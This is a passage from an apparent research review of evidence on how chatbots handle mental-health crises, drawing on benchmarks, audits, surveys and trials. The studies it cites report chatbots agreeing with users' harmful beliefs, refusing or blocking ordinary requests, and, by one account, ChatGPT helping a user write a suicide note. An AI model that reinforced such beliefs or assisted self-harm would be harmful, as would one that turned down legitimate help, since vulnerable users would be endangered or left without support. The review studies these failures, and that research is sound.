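Most tests with simulated users look for the opposite failure. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The study it describes appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with its own criteria for a good reply. The best of 25 models met 88% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71%.

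The models rarely said anything harmful or preachy. They did worse at calming the user down, where the median model met 46% of the criteria. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended resource or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Together, these figures suggest that models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. That is still serious when the subject is suicide, but it is much lower than the 35.3% with a missed step.

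Some of the benchmark's other choices also make models look less protective than they are:

- Only the final reply counts. In 21% of the longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it. A chatbot that gives the number once and then listens can therefore lose marks.
- Every conversation has a criterion for safety disclaimers, because the AI model that drafted the lists had instructions to include one. The median model met 8% of these criteria, but nobody has shown that a disclaimer helps a suicidal person.
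- Long replies score higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, against 320 for a typical model, and a correction for length would move it from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not read 747 words.

The benchmark also revealed a protective behaviour going wrong. One model's replies were empty in 7.5% of conversations, evidently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1% of those in which the user was planning suicide. A benchmark that only rewarded refusals would have scored all these empty replies as successes.

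Other tests measure whether a chatbot makes matters worse over several messages. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a harmful belief. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning chatbot behaviour was widespread and increased from message to message. It was worst with users who had psychosis or mania. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no concerning behaviour.

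The most useful finding of Weilnhammer and colleagues is that risk was highest when a chatbot's ordinary supportiveness reinforced the user's particular problem, for example by sharing the excitement of someone who is manic. Suhas BN and colleagues make a similar point about comfort in exposure therapy, although they warn against too much caution and Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against too little. In the Weilnhammer audit, the simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure and kept trying for up to ten messages, so the results show what can go wrong under pressure but give little evidence of how often it goes wrong in ordinary use.

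*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same caution. It uses 2,160 scenarios built from 18 real cases of serious harm. Of the replies an AI judge classified, it labelled 37% as making the user's situation worse. But the user's messages followed a script in which the illness progressed stage by stage, whatever the chatbot answered. The judge was also given each reply without the conversation before it, so it could not account for a hotline number the chatbot had already provided.

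Despite these weaknesses, too many tests have found dangerous replies for the problem to be an artefact. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 produced very few harmful replies, but the other three produced markedly more, especially about self-harm and suicide. All five also tended to give formulaic replies that did not fit what the user had written, so the same model can be too permissive with one user and too scripted with another. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic ran 300 role plays designed by clinicians and found that leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers but still miss risks that are subtle or develop slowly. A chatbot that does not recognise that a user is suicidal will not refer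 them to help.

### One reply, two verdicts

The score for Gemini's answer to the patient reliving the car crash depends heavily on the criteria. The table scores that answer and the therapist's "SUDS level?" first on a simple referral checklist and then on criteria from the exposure-therapy study.

| Test | Criterion | Gemini's reply | "SUDS level?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral checklist | Acknowledges the distress | Pass | Fail |
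| Referral checklist | Encourages the user to contact someone | Pass | Fail |
| Referral checklist | Mentions a crisis line | Pass | Fail |
| Clinical rubric | Mentions crisis services only if needed | Fail | Pass |
| Clinical rubric | Avoids false reassurance | Fail | Pass |
| Clinical rubric | Keeps to the current stage of treatment | Fail | Pass |

The two sets of criteria give opposite verdicts. A company that relied on the checklist would train its model to answer like Gemini, and might end up with a model that undermines an effective treatment. But the clinical rubric is meant for a patient who has agreed to the exercise and has a therapist to look after them when it ends. If a frightened person typed the same words to a chatbot at home, "SUDS level?" would be a baffling and rather cold reply, and it should fail, as it does on the checklist. Any set of criteria rests on assumptions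 about who the user is and what other help they have, and these also determine the fair comparison condition in a trial.

### What AI judges can settle

AI judges can be about as reliable as an individual clinician. In DistressBench, the panel of three AI judges agreed with clinicians on single criteria somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.73 and 0.64). In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the AI judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41.

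The experts in these comparisons also agreed little with one another. When clinicians rated the safety of each reply in DistressBench's longer conversations, their agreement was close to zero (a kappa of 0.03), and Rein and colleagues withdrew that part of the analysis. According to GeekWire, Mpathic used trained clinicians to score every reply, which avoids the quirks of AI judges but not the disagreement among experts. Both human and AI judges are most dependable on narrow questions, such as whether a reply names a crisis line, and much less dependable on whether the reply was good for the user. A larger panel would only give a more precise average of their opinions.

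### From counting replies to measuring harm

Simulation works well for finding out when a behaviour occurs. Researchers can send the same message to 25 models, change one detail, and repeat the test with each new release. A study of real users would be slower, and wouldn't be allowed to provoke a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. Simulation results can also rule out some harms. For example, if Sonnet hardly ever inserted hotline numbers, it can't have disrupted many exposure exercises with them.

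The percentages don't carry over directly to real use because they come from conversations that researchers chose to write. Nobody knows how often people relive a trauma with a chatbot or turn down a referral ten times in a row. More realistic simulated users would help. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how Transluce, an AI research organisation, adjusted its simulated users to write more like people who talk to AI models.

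Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not measure what happens to a real person. In the earlier worked example, simulation can help estimate how many people are rightly or wrongly referred, but not the benefit *b* or the cost *c*. Suhas BN and colleagues cite an experiment in which 34.4% of conversations with character chatbots left a virtual user with worse scores on psychiatric questionnaires. An AI model filled in the questionnaires as it predicted a depressed person would, so the result is evidence of harm to real people only if those predictions are right.

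In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) reports from clinical experience that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Like Ni and Yang, Morrin draws on psychotherapy to warn that abrupt refusals may do harm, but accepts that the comparison does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. To find out, researchers would have to compare different ways of ending a conversation and ask people afterwards how agitated they felt, how they slept and whether they sought help.

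## What users, clinicians and complaints report

Surveys and interviews can show how people felt when a chatbot refused to help them or referred them elsewhere, and what they did next. But they can't show how those people would have fared with a different reply, and they miss everyone who didn't answer.

### How users and clinicians rate refusals

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had been refused while seeking support, so both groups read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone. They rated the effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral.

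Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for the effect within the same day and 4.07 for the effect over days, weeks or longer. All four averages are close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely, so many people thought the refusals were harmful and many thought they were helpful.

Tang and colleagues report no significance tests. If each participant counts once, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 0.5 points, so a gap of 0.43 could easily be due to chance. The difference between short-term and long-term ratings reflects a prediction, because participants had to guess how a stranger would feel weeks later.

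Tang and colleagues found their scenarios by searching the news and Reddit's mental health forums for phrases such as "refuse", "guardrails" and "stopped working". Only 18 of the 2,791 results described a relevant refusal, and the researchers condensed these into seven scenarios. Most were bad experiences, which they acknowledge, noting that satisfactory interactions often go unrecorded. Someone who calls the hotline a chatbot suggested and feels better has little reason to post that the chatbot stopped working. Near-neutral ratings for mostly bad cases therefore give little support to the idea that refusals usually harm people, though they don't show that refusals help either.

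### Before, during and after a refusal

Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They concluded that users experience a refusal in five phases, and that harm or benefit can arise in each.

- **Expectations.** One man had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and came to see ChatGPT as a friend, so its refusal felt like losing one. A clinician contrasted this with therapy, where she warns patients at the start that she must act if she thinks they may kill themselves.
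- **Trigger.** Users often felt misread. An older man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. A woman who asked about ritual uses of a prayer got the answer "I can't break curses for you."
- **Wording.** One woman felt shame at flat refusals but still preferred them to soft ones, because she could at least tell what was happening. She called the soft kind "camouflaged".
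- **Referral.** The older man felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. Clinicians generally supported referrals, because nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret whatever else the chatbot writes.
- **Aftermath.** One man accepted that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". The woman who had asked about prayer switched to Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance.

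The man who had seen ChatGPT as a friend resented its referral at first, but later judged it right and wished he had listened sooner. A survey would have counted him as hurt by the referral that evening and satisfied with it later. His later approval does not prove that the referral helped him, just as the gratitude of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study did not prove that they had benefited. He also called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and the same message might have been useless to someone two hours away.

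Six interviews are too few to show how common any of these reactions is. The clinicians' views are limited because they were mostly judging written descriptions of other people's conversations, and because they are professionally responsible for avoiding harm, which may make a referral look like the safer choice regardless of its effects.

### Accounts of using AI in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. (The numbers match those of Tang and colleagues by coincidence.) Each user described their most memorable conversation, and about 79% were satisfied with it. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 16% went to sleep.

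Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed without calling.

Ajmani and colleagues fairly conclude that referrals from chatbots can make distress worse, but their claim that referrals do not lead people to helplines is too strong. In the Koko trial, at least 16% of flagged users in the control group said they had tried a crisis service. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 volunteers, who wrote about a memorable conversation with an AI. Someone who got a number, closed the chat and called might remember the call instead and never answer such a survey. Only four of the 53 were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so many of the others may not have thought a helpline was meant for them.

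The frustrated user's outcome is also hard to judge. Ajmani and colleagues think the referrals increased this person's distress, but they also regard going to sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. There is even less evidence about younger users. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, no research has examined whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend or how they fare if they do.

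### What people at higher risk experienced

A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), compares people at different levels of risk. Its 202 respondents were American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves in the past year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

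Participants reported how often a chatbot had behaved in each of 15 ways over the past year. Those who had experienced a behaviour at least "rarely" then judged whether a chatbot should behave like that.

| Behaviour | Experienced at least rarely | Of those who judged it: should | It depends | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 18.0% | 1.7% |
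| Suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer | 85.1% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
| Gave generic or repetitive replies | 81.2% | 8.1% | 27.5% | 64.4% |
| Agreed with everything the user wrote | 73.8% | 6.8% | 24.7% | 68.5% |

The 81.2% is the share of the whole sample who, at least once in a year of emotional conversations, got replies that were generic or repetitive or that mostly restated what they had written. One dull answer about a bad day at work would count, so the figure is not the share of suicidal users who get a canned crisis message. The 64.4% who objected are a share of the 160 people who had received such replies and judged them, so the objectors make up about half of the full sample.

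Crisis referrals, by contrast, were popular. (The 80.3% approval above comes from the paper's detailed table, but its text gives 97.9%.) Approval is weak evidence of their effect, however. People whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86), though the interval is wide enough to include a useful effect. Suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with more contact with trusted people (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). This is promising, but chatbots may mostly suggest friends to users who have mentioned having some.

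Chatbots' promises of confidentiality are a better example of why it is risky to rely on users' approval. Seven in ten people who had received such a promise thought it was appropriate, although a chatbot cannot guarantee what happens to a conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers not to make these promises, and found that people who reported more of them also relied more on AI.

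People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants but more drawbacks, including more reliance on it and more harmful or destabilising experiences. In the whole sample, 54.0% had at some point seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts and 66.7% among those with them. Of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 had seen such behaviour.

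Yet only 3.0% of all participants described their conversations as harmful often or very often. The gap exists partly because one question covered anything that happened even rarely, while the other covered frequent experiences. But users may also fail to recognise harm in a reply that agrees with them. If so, they will tend to notice an irritating safeguard more readily than a missing one, and self-reports will understate the danger of too little protection. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused the difference between the groups, because people in a worse state may raise more dangerous subjects.

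### What people at higher risk wanted

Participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who writes that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Three replies showed crisis resources or handed the person to a human early. The other three put conversation first, such as by asking what kind of help the person wanted. Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the first three from that of the other three to get a score, which can range from +3 (handover always preferred) to −3 (conversation always preferred).

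| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people closest to danger had the weakest preference for resources and handover, although clinical guidelines would favour escalation most strongly for them. Their score near zero means that they ranked the two kinds of reply about equally on average, not that they rejected referrals, and some may have had strong views either way. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources.

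People at high risk may dislike escalation because they know better than others what a handover is like. About a fifth of the sample had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent who cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease worried that being admitted to hospital would leave him with nobody to watch him. But a suicidal person may also dislike escalation because it could stop them from attempting suicide. The survey can't separate these explanations, and people's preferences about an imagined conversation are weak evidence of what would actually keep them alive.

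### Where the reports come from

The complaints researchers find depend heavily on where they look. Tang and colleagues searched for refusals and mostly found people who resented them. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two other Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The most common group of concerns in these posts was difficulty controlling one's own use. Some of the posters might have welcomed more interruptions. Neither collection shows which problem is more common among users in general.

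*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, found inadequate crisis detection in 21 of 27 studies and misfiring safeguards in four. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, because a study counts once no matter how many cases it found, and many researchers set out to look for missed crises. Still, anyone who reads only the complaints about refusals will miss a problem that most of the studies found.

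*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit in general practice, includes three patients who said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations. Several patients had found the replies dismissive or invalidating. These reports give doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots, but three cases cannot show that the conversations caused the worsening. The dismissive replies might have been scripted referrals or ordinary answers that overlooked the person's distress, and these two problems need nearly opposite remedies.

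### Why complaint rates mislead

A company that wants to know whether a safety message harms users will probably look at complaints first, because it already has them. There is little research on who complains about chatbots, but the interviews suggest several reasons why the number of complaints could be far too low or too high.

Many harmed users will never complain. The woman who switched to Gemini solved her problem by leaving. The man who felt that nobody could help him had little reason to expect help from a feedback form. Others may not realise that a safety feature caused their problem. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and found users describing refusals as malfunctions. A company might file such complaints as technical faults.

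People who die cannot complain, so a company counting user complaints would have no record of cases like that of Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie, which the suicide-prevention website Speaking of Suicide (2025) discusses. By Reiley's account, ChatGPT advised Sophie to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people who loved her, but also helped her write a suicide note.

However, some complaints come from people whom the message did not harm. Users who are attached to a chatbot talk to it often, notice when its manner changes and care enough to write in. Those who write fluently are also more likely to produce a complaint that someone at the company reads. A person who used the chatbot once, at three in the morning, is less likely to write in or to have a complaint read. Anger can also follow a useful intervention, as it may have for the man near the crisis centre. If the company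 had removed the referral because of complaints like the one he might have written, it would have removed something he later valued.

Praise from users is no more reliable. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a survey in which 92% of young people who had got mental health advice from AI rated it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warned that these ratings might reflect flattery rather than good advice.

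### A hypothetical comparison of two versions

Suppose a company tests two versions of a crisis message, each on 10,000 flagged users. Both give a hotline number, but Version A then ends the conversation while Version B continues it. The two versions are equally good for everyone they don't harm.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users harmed | 300 | 200 |
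| Share of harmed users who complain | 5% | 20% |
| Complaints | 15 | 40 |
| Complaints per 10,000 flagged users | 15 | 40 |

Version A harms 100 more people than version B but gets less than half as many complaints, so a company that chose by complaint rate would pick the worse version. This difference in complaints is plausible because users of version B are still in the conversation and can say what is wrong, while users of version A have nobody to tell and may close the app.

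A smaller difference would give the same ranking. Version A harms 1.5 times as many people as version B, so complaint counts will wrongly make version B look worse whenever its harmed users are more than 1.5 times as likely to complain as version A's.

Unharmed users can distort the comparison even more, because there are so many of them. If 1% of the 9,800 unharmed users of version B complain that the message was annoying, they add 98 complaints, which is 71% of the new total of 138. The company could then cut complaints sharply by making the message less annoying, without helping any of the 200 harmed users.

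In reality the company would not know the second row of the table. It can't estimate harm from complaints without knowing how likely harmed users are to complain, and the complaints don't contain that information. It would have to contact a random sample of flagged users in each group, including those who didn't complain, and ask everyone the same questions.

Outside organisations can supply some of the missing evidence. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) describes a study of what people told Crisis Text Line, an American support service, about chatbots in over 12,000 conversations in 2025. Such records include people who left a chatbot without complaining. But they cover only people who reached a crisis service, so they would overstate how often referrals succeed.

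### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are most useful for finding out how a safety message might do harm, so that a trial can measure it. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that clients often get upset when a therapist has to tell others about a suicide risk, and decide to say nothing next time. A therapist can hope to repair the relationship, but the clinician doubted that an AI could. Speaking of Suicide predicts that far fewer suicidal people would confide in a chatbot that alerted the police or hotline staff. The older man whom the chatbot had sent to a doctor started to wonder what the company would do with his information. These accounts make it more plausible that users learn to hide their distress, which is a reason to ask trial participants whether they have started to hold things back.

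Users also notice wording. One woman preferred a message from the companion app Replika saying it was "still learning how to talk about this topic", because it did not blame her. A clinician suggested asking which of two crisis lines the person would be more likely to use, since even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. Both ideas would be easy to test. Replika's wording may not be quite truthful if the app avoids the topic because of a safety rule, and that could matter to users. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked what people wanted from AI in emotional conversations, honesty about its limits ranked first of seven qualities and warmth ranked last.

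Interviews can also reveal people whom a safeguard's designers had not considered. The scripted user in the simulations by Nepal and colleagues had no personal circumstances, whereas real people may have reasons to turn down a referral, such as caring for a husband who cannot be left alone. Tang and colleagues interviewed a disabled woman who was upset by advice to take a walk outside, which she found insensitive to people who can't.

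For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 teenagers, aged 14 to 18, who injure themselves. Some said self-injury kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts, and they were frustrated with adults who tried to stop it without asking why they did it. A chatbot that answers every mention of self-injury with an instruction to stop and a hotline number could repeat that mistake. These teenagers still need protection, since self-injury is associated with a higher risk of suicide attempts. For safety reasons, the researchers excluded anyone who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan and meant to act on it, so the study can't show what a crisis referral is like for the teenagers who most need one.

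## Randomized experiments with people talking to AI systems

Thousands of people have talked to chatbots in randomized trials lasting several weeks. Most of these trials varied something other than a protective behaviour, such as the chatbot's warmth or whether people used one at all. One trial varied a chatbot's safety instructions and followed up with participants weeks later, but the two versions it compared were not very different.

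### A trial of safety instructions

In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, and about 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

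The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied in three ways (a 2×2×2 design). The safety instructions were minimal or detailed, the advice was general or specific, and the chatbot did or did not have personal information about the participant. About 1,000 people therefore got each version of the safety instructions. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

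The minimal version told the model that it was an expert in therapy and medicine and should keep the user safe. The detailed version had fifteen instructions, including to check whether its advice could be unsuitable for the user, refer the user to an expert when it lacked the expertise to help, mention services such as suicide prevention helplines when it could not give the help the user needed, and make sure the conversation could continue naturally.

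These instructions changed the replies only a little, making them about seven words longer on average and slightly less likely to give advice. The researchers found no effect on whether participants followed the advice or felt better for it. They also found no effect on a well-being score combining ten questionnaires, either straight after the conversation or at follow-up.

Since an average can hide serious harm to a few people, the researchers also counted participants whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition had deteriorated, and the safety instructions made no detectable difference.

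### What the null result rules out

The trial could detect small average effects. Participants whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 points higher on well-being at follow-up (interval 0.01 to 0.08), probably about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The trial would probably also have detected a much larger average effect of the safety instructions, good or bad.

It was less sensitive to harm among a minority. With about 1,000 people per version and 7% of them deteriorating, the difference between versions in the share who deteriorate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial needed more than 12,000 patients to detect an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the share who harmed themselves.

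Participants whose chatbot had the minimal instructions were also fairly well protected:

- Those instructions still told the model to keep the user safe, though not how.
- A separate model checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, the researchers estimate, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.
- All participants got information about mental health support at the end of each session, so even those with the minimal version received a kind of referral.

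The trial therefore compared conversations that already had strong safeguards with conversations that had slightly stronger ones. Most participants also brought fairly minor problems, so few can have needed a helpline. The trial is good evidence that detailed safety instructions neither help nor harm ordinary adults much after one conversation, but very weak evidence about how a crisis referral affects someone who is suicidal.

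### What the hobby group adds

At follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Those who had followed it were more likely to say that it made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more. But people in the control group who had followed advice about their hobbies reported the same benefits, so the advice itself may not explain them. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change something, or may think that researchers want to hear that it helped.

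The control group also shows why it matters when well-being is measured. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). A trial of refusals that measured distress only at the end of the chat might similarly find a harm that would not last.

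Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot conversation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### Ratings of refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the style of refusals directly. They asked 480 Americans to play the part of a user with a given motive. In one scenario, the user asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. The replies came in five styles:

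| Style | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without admitting that it is holding back |
| Full compliance | Answers the request completely |

Each participant rated eight replies, which gave 3,840 ratings of each quality. People liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance was the most popular way of refusing, and it lowered ratings such as satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The user's motive had almost no effect on ratings overall, and people preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone malicious. People given a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than those given a harmless one, even though refusing was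 justified only in their case.

Preference ratings therefore can't be the only test of a safeguard. A safety test must be able to score a chatbot lower for helping with something harmful, but the chatbot scored higher in these ratings when it did so. A company that chose its safeguards by ratings alone would end up with none, and would face the most pressure to remove the most justified refusals.

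The experiment shows that a safeguard's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is needed. It doesn't show that suicidal people would prefer a chatbot that described methods of suicide, because the participants were only acting, the researchers had screened the replies to ensure they contained nothing harmful, and most of the refusals protected other people rather than the user.

The high ratings for partial compliance are also hard to interpret. Participants may have liked these replies because they did not notice that the chatbot was refusing. Tang and colleagues interviewed one woman who disliked soft refusals for being "camouflaged". Ratings of a single exchange don't measure how users feel when they realise later that a chatbot was evading their request. Ratings are more useful for choosing between two messages that are known to protect users equally well.

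### A cooler chatbot

Preferences can also change as people get used to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to create five versions, ranging from warm and relationship-seeking to cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

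Developers who worry about dependence could make their chatbots less warm, so this experiment is close to a trial of a protective behaviour. At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the less warm ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. The warmer versions also left people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in AI companionship in future.

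After four weeks, warmth had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval is strong evidence that a cooler manner did the average participant almost no emotional harm or good. Warmth also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. The trial did not test whether people who already depend on a warm chatbot would react differently if it suddenly turned cold.

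One result hints that a cold ending can hurt. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Because people chose whether to say goodbye, this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial. It also measured passing mood, not lasting distress.

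### Other trials lasting weeks

Three more trials show that researchers can follow chatbot users for weeks, although none of them randomized a protective behaviour.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial this small could easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomize how humanlike it seemed.

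*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT. They assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation, by text or with one of two voices, for four weeks. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to how people fared. Those who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

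In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, among 160 adults over two weeks in 2023. One version used generative AI, and the other followed fixed rules. Both groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar sense of a bond with the chatbot. Users said the generative version understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one.

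The Woebot team monitored adverse events throughout and had a plan for stopping the trial if a serious one occurred. They recorded no serious events and attributed no adverse events to the app. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because zero events among the 81 people in the generative group is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, which paid for the trial.

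As a protective behaviour, Woebot offered a list of helplines to users when a detector found signs that they intended to harm themselves or others. The detector flagged about 30 participants, even though the trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent or a suicide attempt in the past year. Both groups had the same detector and offer, so the trial could not show whether the offer helped anybody.

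### Taking a break and starting to chat

The closest experiment to a trial of break reminders had people stop using AI altogether. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks.

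The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was still there two weeks after the break. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

The result is plausible but not certain. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a long break to do them good. The bonus was $80 for keeping to the 14 days and $5.71 for keeping to one day, which may help explain why 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. The results were similar after adjusting for this uneven dropout, but the adjustment could account only for measured characteristics.

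*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) describes a French experiment that did the reverse, asking people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days while a control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the group that chatted, and life satisfaction fell. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that many of the 12,365 participants enjoyed the conversations. The chatting group also rated theirs as more pleasant than the control group did, so measuring enjoyment alone would have given the wrong answer here too.

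These two experiments suggest that many users would lose little if a safeguard interrupted an ordinary chat, and some might gain. In the earlier worked example, this would make the harm *c* from a false positive small. The experiments don't show that a pop-up helps, because a user can dismiss it and carry on. Their results are also averages over mostly healthy adults, so they are weak evidence about somebody who relies on a chatbot to get through a bad night.

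### Labels that identify the chatbot as AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that resembles a reminder that a chatbot is not human. Before discussing a policy issue with a chatbot, about 1,500 people were randomly assigned to see a label identifying it as AI, a disclosure about its intent to persuade, or, in the control group, neither.

Afterwards, 98% of the control group correctly answered that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of each other group. This supports the argument by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that reminders correct a mistake few people make. However, participants saw the label only once, before a single conversation about policy, and the experiment measured persuasion, not loneliness. It therefore can't show whether repeated reminders hurt or help someone attached to an AI companion. Critics of the reminder laws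 point out in MSUToday (2026) that the requirement lacks strong research evidence, but so does the claim that reminders do harm.

### The missing comparisons

No published trial up to December 2026 appears to have randomized a crisis referral, a recurring non-human reminder, a break reminder or the ending of a conversation in an AI chatbot and then measured how users fared. The Koko trial came close for referrals, but it took place on a peer-support app, and both groups saw the same list of crisis services. These are the comparisons that are missing:

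| Protective behaviour | Users | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | People who mention suicidal thoughts | A hotline number and a change of subject, or the same number and continued support | Distress, self-harm and contact with care over the following weeks |
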